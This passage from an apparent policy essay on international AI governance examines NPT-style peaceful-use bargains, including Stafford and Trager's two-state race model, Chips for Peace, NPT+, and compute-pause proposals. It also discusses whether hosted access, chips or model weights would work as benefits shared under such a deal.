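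Latency is one of the concepts that apply well to general models, because it concerns how long a conversion would take and who would see it. The NPT's compromise, which permits nearly everything short of the bomb, applies much less well, because so little time separates a permitted capability from the forbidden one.

Design choices partly determine the distance between a permitted capability and a forbidden one. A 2024 study of a missile treaty, one of the works Hatz reviewed, argues that future inspections of AI will depend on making permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart. Rocket engineers did this for space launchers and missiles more or less by accident, because the two turned out to have different requirements. AI developers, however, have so far had commercial reasons to sell one model for both permitted and restricted uses.

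## Proposals for a peaceful-use bargain on AI

Several researchers have proposed that the countries leading in AI share some of its benefits with countries that agree to give up its most dangerous forms. Most of the proposals borrow from the NPT. They all face the difficulty that no court or police force could make countries keep such a deal. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) use a mathematical model to work out when two rivals would keep it without being forced to.

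### A race between two states

In the model, two states build up AI knowledge one discovery at a time, and one of them starts ahead. Each round goes as follows:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1 unit.
2. A state that does research may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. If a discovery turns out to be "transformative", the race ends. In every later round the winner gains something and the loser pays something.
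4. Otherwise, the state that is ahead decides how much of its knowledge to share.

Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. The two states split the value of discoveries they both know about, and the leader keeps the full value of those only it knows about. Neither state can tell in advance which discovery will be the transformative one.

Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the sharing ends permanently and the laggard is free to race.

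Suppose the leader has ten discoveries and the laggard has eight of them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each discovery is worth 0.9 a round, and both sides lose an average of 0.25 to accidents for each state doing research.

| Value per round | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| From knowledge | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| After costs, if both race | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| After costs, under the deal | 4.15 | 3.35 |

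Both states do better in that round under the deal, because only one pays for research and there are fewer accidents. But the laggard gives up its chance of winning, and in this example the winner gains 1 and the other state loses 4 in every later round. The leader gives up half the value of each discovery it shares.

With these numbers, the deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If it is one ahead, the laggard would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking. If it is three or more ahead, the leader would rather keep its discoveries, because it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when the stakes are high and ordinary discoveries are moderately valuable. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, with or without a deal. If they are worth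 too much, no deal works.

Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager lowered the loser's penalty from 4 to 1 in their model, the laggard would accept a deal however far behind it was, but the leader would not share because it had too little to fear from a race.

Real governments would struggle to tell whether their own gap was in the right range. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a later model of an AI race, starts with a follower six months behind the leader. It distinguishes this lag from how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead, which depends on how fast knowledge spreads. If the leader stood still, the follower might therefore catch up in much less than six months.

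### Why payments can fail where sharing works

The leader could pay the laggard not to race, but the gap between them would then grow. Suppose the gap starts at two discoveries and grows by one a year, and the laggard would give up racing once five behind. At five, the leader could stop paying without risk. The laggard would foresee this, so it would start racing again at four, while it still had a chance. The leader would therefore gain little by paying at three, so it would stop then. By the same reasoning, the deal fails from the start.

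Sharing technology avoids this problem because the gap stays at two, so the laggard can always threaten to start racing again. A single large payment doesn't help, since the laggard could take the money and race. Payments work in some versions of the model, including some where sharing does not, but they tend to fail when discoveries come quickly and the transformative one is still far off.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more optimistic about payments, finding that promising rivals a large enough share of the winner's prize can remove the incentive to race. But the winner would pay only after winning, when the loser has the least power to insist on payment. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to a nonprofit, but it was later reported to be planning to drop this arrangement to attract investors (Dennis, Manning and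 colleagues, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, 2025).

Sharing can also survive poor monitoring. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret while still receiving technology. Secret research gains it nothing if the transformative discovery is far off, or if accidents are damaging or are likely enough to expose it. In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader shares something on a fixed schedule. The deal can collapse through bad luck, because a leader with nothing new to share looks like it is cheating. Stafford and Trager tested these problems separately, so their results don't show what happens when neither side can see what the other is doing.

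### How well the NPT fits the model

Stafford and Trager present the NPT as a real-world example of the Goldilocks effect. In their account, the nuclear powers agreed to share civilian technology because several countries could soon have built bombs. Most other countries were far enough from a bomb to prefer help with nuclear energy. They acknowledge that the leaders already had the bomb, and that the treaty has many parties instead of two.

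The NPT fits the model less closely than this suggests. In the model, sharing works because it keeps the laggard able to race. Enrichment and reprocessing plants would have done the most to preserve that ability, but the NPT's negotiators refused to promise them to anyone, and suppliers later mostly stopped selling them. Most members still kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons, so alliances and the fear of nuclear-armed neighbours probably mattered more than they do in the model.

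Many of the states that gave up nuclear weapons were also protected by a nuclear power. Stafford and Trager note that such states will take risks that major powers would not. The NPT is therefore better evidence that a similar deal on AI could work between a leading country and its smaller partners than between the United States and China.

### What each scheme would exchange

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a deal led by the United States and its allies. The NPT is a better precedent for this kind of deal. Members would hold the most capable general-purpose AI to common safety standards and share the benefits with poorer members. They would also keep advanced chips and high-risk models away from non-members. O'Keefe argues that this is feasible because the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

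*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes "NPT+", a scheme that would leave the most powerful AI to a few major powers. The powers would agree on rules for using it and compensate everyone else. The scheme needs less inspection than most, because tracking chips across borders is easier than checking how a country uses them at home.

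Emery-Xu and colleagues think NPT+ would be enough only if the temptation to take risks fades as AI improves. In the nuclear case, the superpowers gained little from extra warheads once each could survive a first strike and retaliate. If every improvement in AI instead tempts developers to take new risks, limiting the number of developers only delays an accident.

Some more recent proposals would share AI technology or its benefits, while others would mainly restrict AI development. Dennis and colleagues list ways to make AI's benefits conditional on joining safety agreements. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, recommended giving countries tiered access to American chips and using the chips as leverage. By contrast, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training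 a model above a set amount of computing.

| Scheme | What members receive | What they give up | Who checks | What happens to a state that leaves or cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Cheaper access to models, reserved computing, training or cash | Unsafe frontier AI, and sales of high-risk AI to outsiders | International experts, other members and national intelligence agencies | Expulsion, and loss of advanced chips and software |
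| NPT+ | Economic benefits, perhaps through hosted models | Developing the most powerful AI, unless they are in the club | Mainly the major powers, by tracking chips | Export controls and pressure from the major powers |
| Conditional benefit sharing | Computing, access to models or money | AI development that breaks agreed safety standards | Depends on the deal; cloud companies could check how customers use computing | Loss of whatever the provider can still withdraw |
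| Compute Pause Button | Mainly the safety of a common pause | Training above the limit | Auditors, using a chip registry and controls built into chips | Fines, seized chips or chips that refuse to run |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes further than the Pause Button by banning some research. It admits that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

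These schemes permit or forbid AI based on its capability, computing or safety, not on whether it is a tool or an agent. A country could therefore still build agents from any general model it was allowed to have.

### Whether sharing AI also shares latency

How much latency a country gains depends on what it receives. With hosted access, customers send questions to a model that runs on the company's computers. This resembles supplying reactor fuel, because the customer gets the benefit without the means of production. Handing over the model's weights, the numbers produced in training that make it work, is more like handing over an enrichment plant. The recipient can run the model in private, retrain it and give away copies. This makes weights harder to inspect than an enrichment plant, which stays in one place where inspectors can visit it.

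| What a country receives | Closest nuclear counterpart | What it keeps after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Reactor fuel | The answers it has saved |
| Rented computing | Enrichment done abroad for a customer | Whatever it has downloaded |
| Chips | Centrifuges | The chips, unless the seller can disable them |
| Weights | An enrichment plant that copies itself | Everything |

Hosted access still gives a customer some latency, because the customer can build an agent around the hosted model or use its answers to train another model, as Xiao and colleagues did.

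But customers of a hosted model are more exposed to a cutoff than buyers of reactor fuel, because a provider can end access at once, while a power station can run for months on fuel it already has. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could break its promise and leave recipients worse off than if they had never relied on it. One of their options, a pool of computing that several states own jointly, could work like a fuel bank if it also held copies of useful models.

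Choosing what benefit to offer is a problem for any bargain on AI. O'Keefe wants benefits that make members stronger but that a member cannot take with it if it defects, and hosted access comes closest to this. But Stafford and Trager treat hosted access as a form of payment, because the customer uses the technology without learning how it works. Such a deal could fail for the same reason payments do, which is that the leader would pull further ahead until the customer could no longer threaten to compete. Sharing model weights would protect the recipient much better, but it would also help the recipient race.

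A compromise might be to release model weights after a delay, so that the leader stays a fixed distance ahead. Stafford and Trager suggest a similar arrangement, in which the leader shares all its research up to a certain date. However, Dennis and colleagues point out that most of the world can already download models close to the best available. If anyone can get a similar model free, the offer of an older one gives states little reason to join the agreement or to fear expulsion from it. Releasing an older model that could still cause serious harm would also be dangerous, because nobody could recall it.

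Hosted access and rented computing therefore look like the better offer for most countries. They suit partners that never planned to compete, much as imported fuel suits most countries with reactors, but a serious rival would want technology it could keep.

### A rich states' club

NPT+ would divide the world into countries that are allowed to build the most powerful AI and those that are not. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that guaranteed access to the economic benefits would soften this division, but concede that it is probably unavoidable. O'Keefe would open membership to most states and let the states receiving benefits take the lead in deciding what those benefits should be.

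Poorer countries have reason to doubt such guarantees. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target in 2023. They also warn that powerful states could use shared AI to pressure the countries that depend on it. A treaty could reduce this problem by specifying how much computing or access each member receives and on what grounds a supplier may cut it off. The NPT specified neither, and its members have argued about supply since.

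### Private developers

Treaties bind governments, but companies build most of the leading AI models. Emery-Xu and colleagues see some advantage in this, because companies must obey the law wherever they do business. Even countries with weak AI industries have fined multinationals billions of dollars. However, the researchers expect governments to take more control as AI becomes more powerful.

O'Keefe likewise thinks Chips for Peace would work best if private companies do most of the development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government may regulate a company leniently if it considers the company vital to national security, and it would find its own military projects even harder to regulate. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case of major powers accepting verified limits on a powerful military technology for which they had no substitute. This finding counts more against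 a deal between the United States and China than against one that asks smaller countries to abstain.

### No agreed view of the danger

The NPT's negotiators knew what a nuclear bomb was and what it could do, but nobody knows which AI system will be the first to warrant a ban. In Stafford and Trager's model, this uncertainty does not prevent a deal, and they think it may even help, because rivals compete harder when they know exactly what they need to win. However, the model assumes that both states agree on how likely the transformative discovery is and how much is at stake, and real governments might disagree about both.

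O'Keefe would start by testing models for specific dangerous abilities and leave the rest to national law. The United States and China may be able to agree on such testing. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a 2026 commentary, finds that they agree most strongly on testing the most capable models before release. In June, President Trump ordered agencies to design a framework that would give the government up to 30 days with a model before its public release. However, developers would take part voluntarily, and even if both governments test their models, they may disagree about which results should stop a release.
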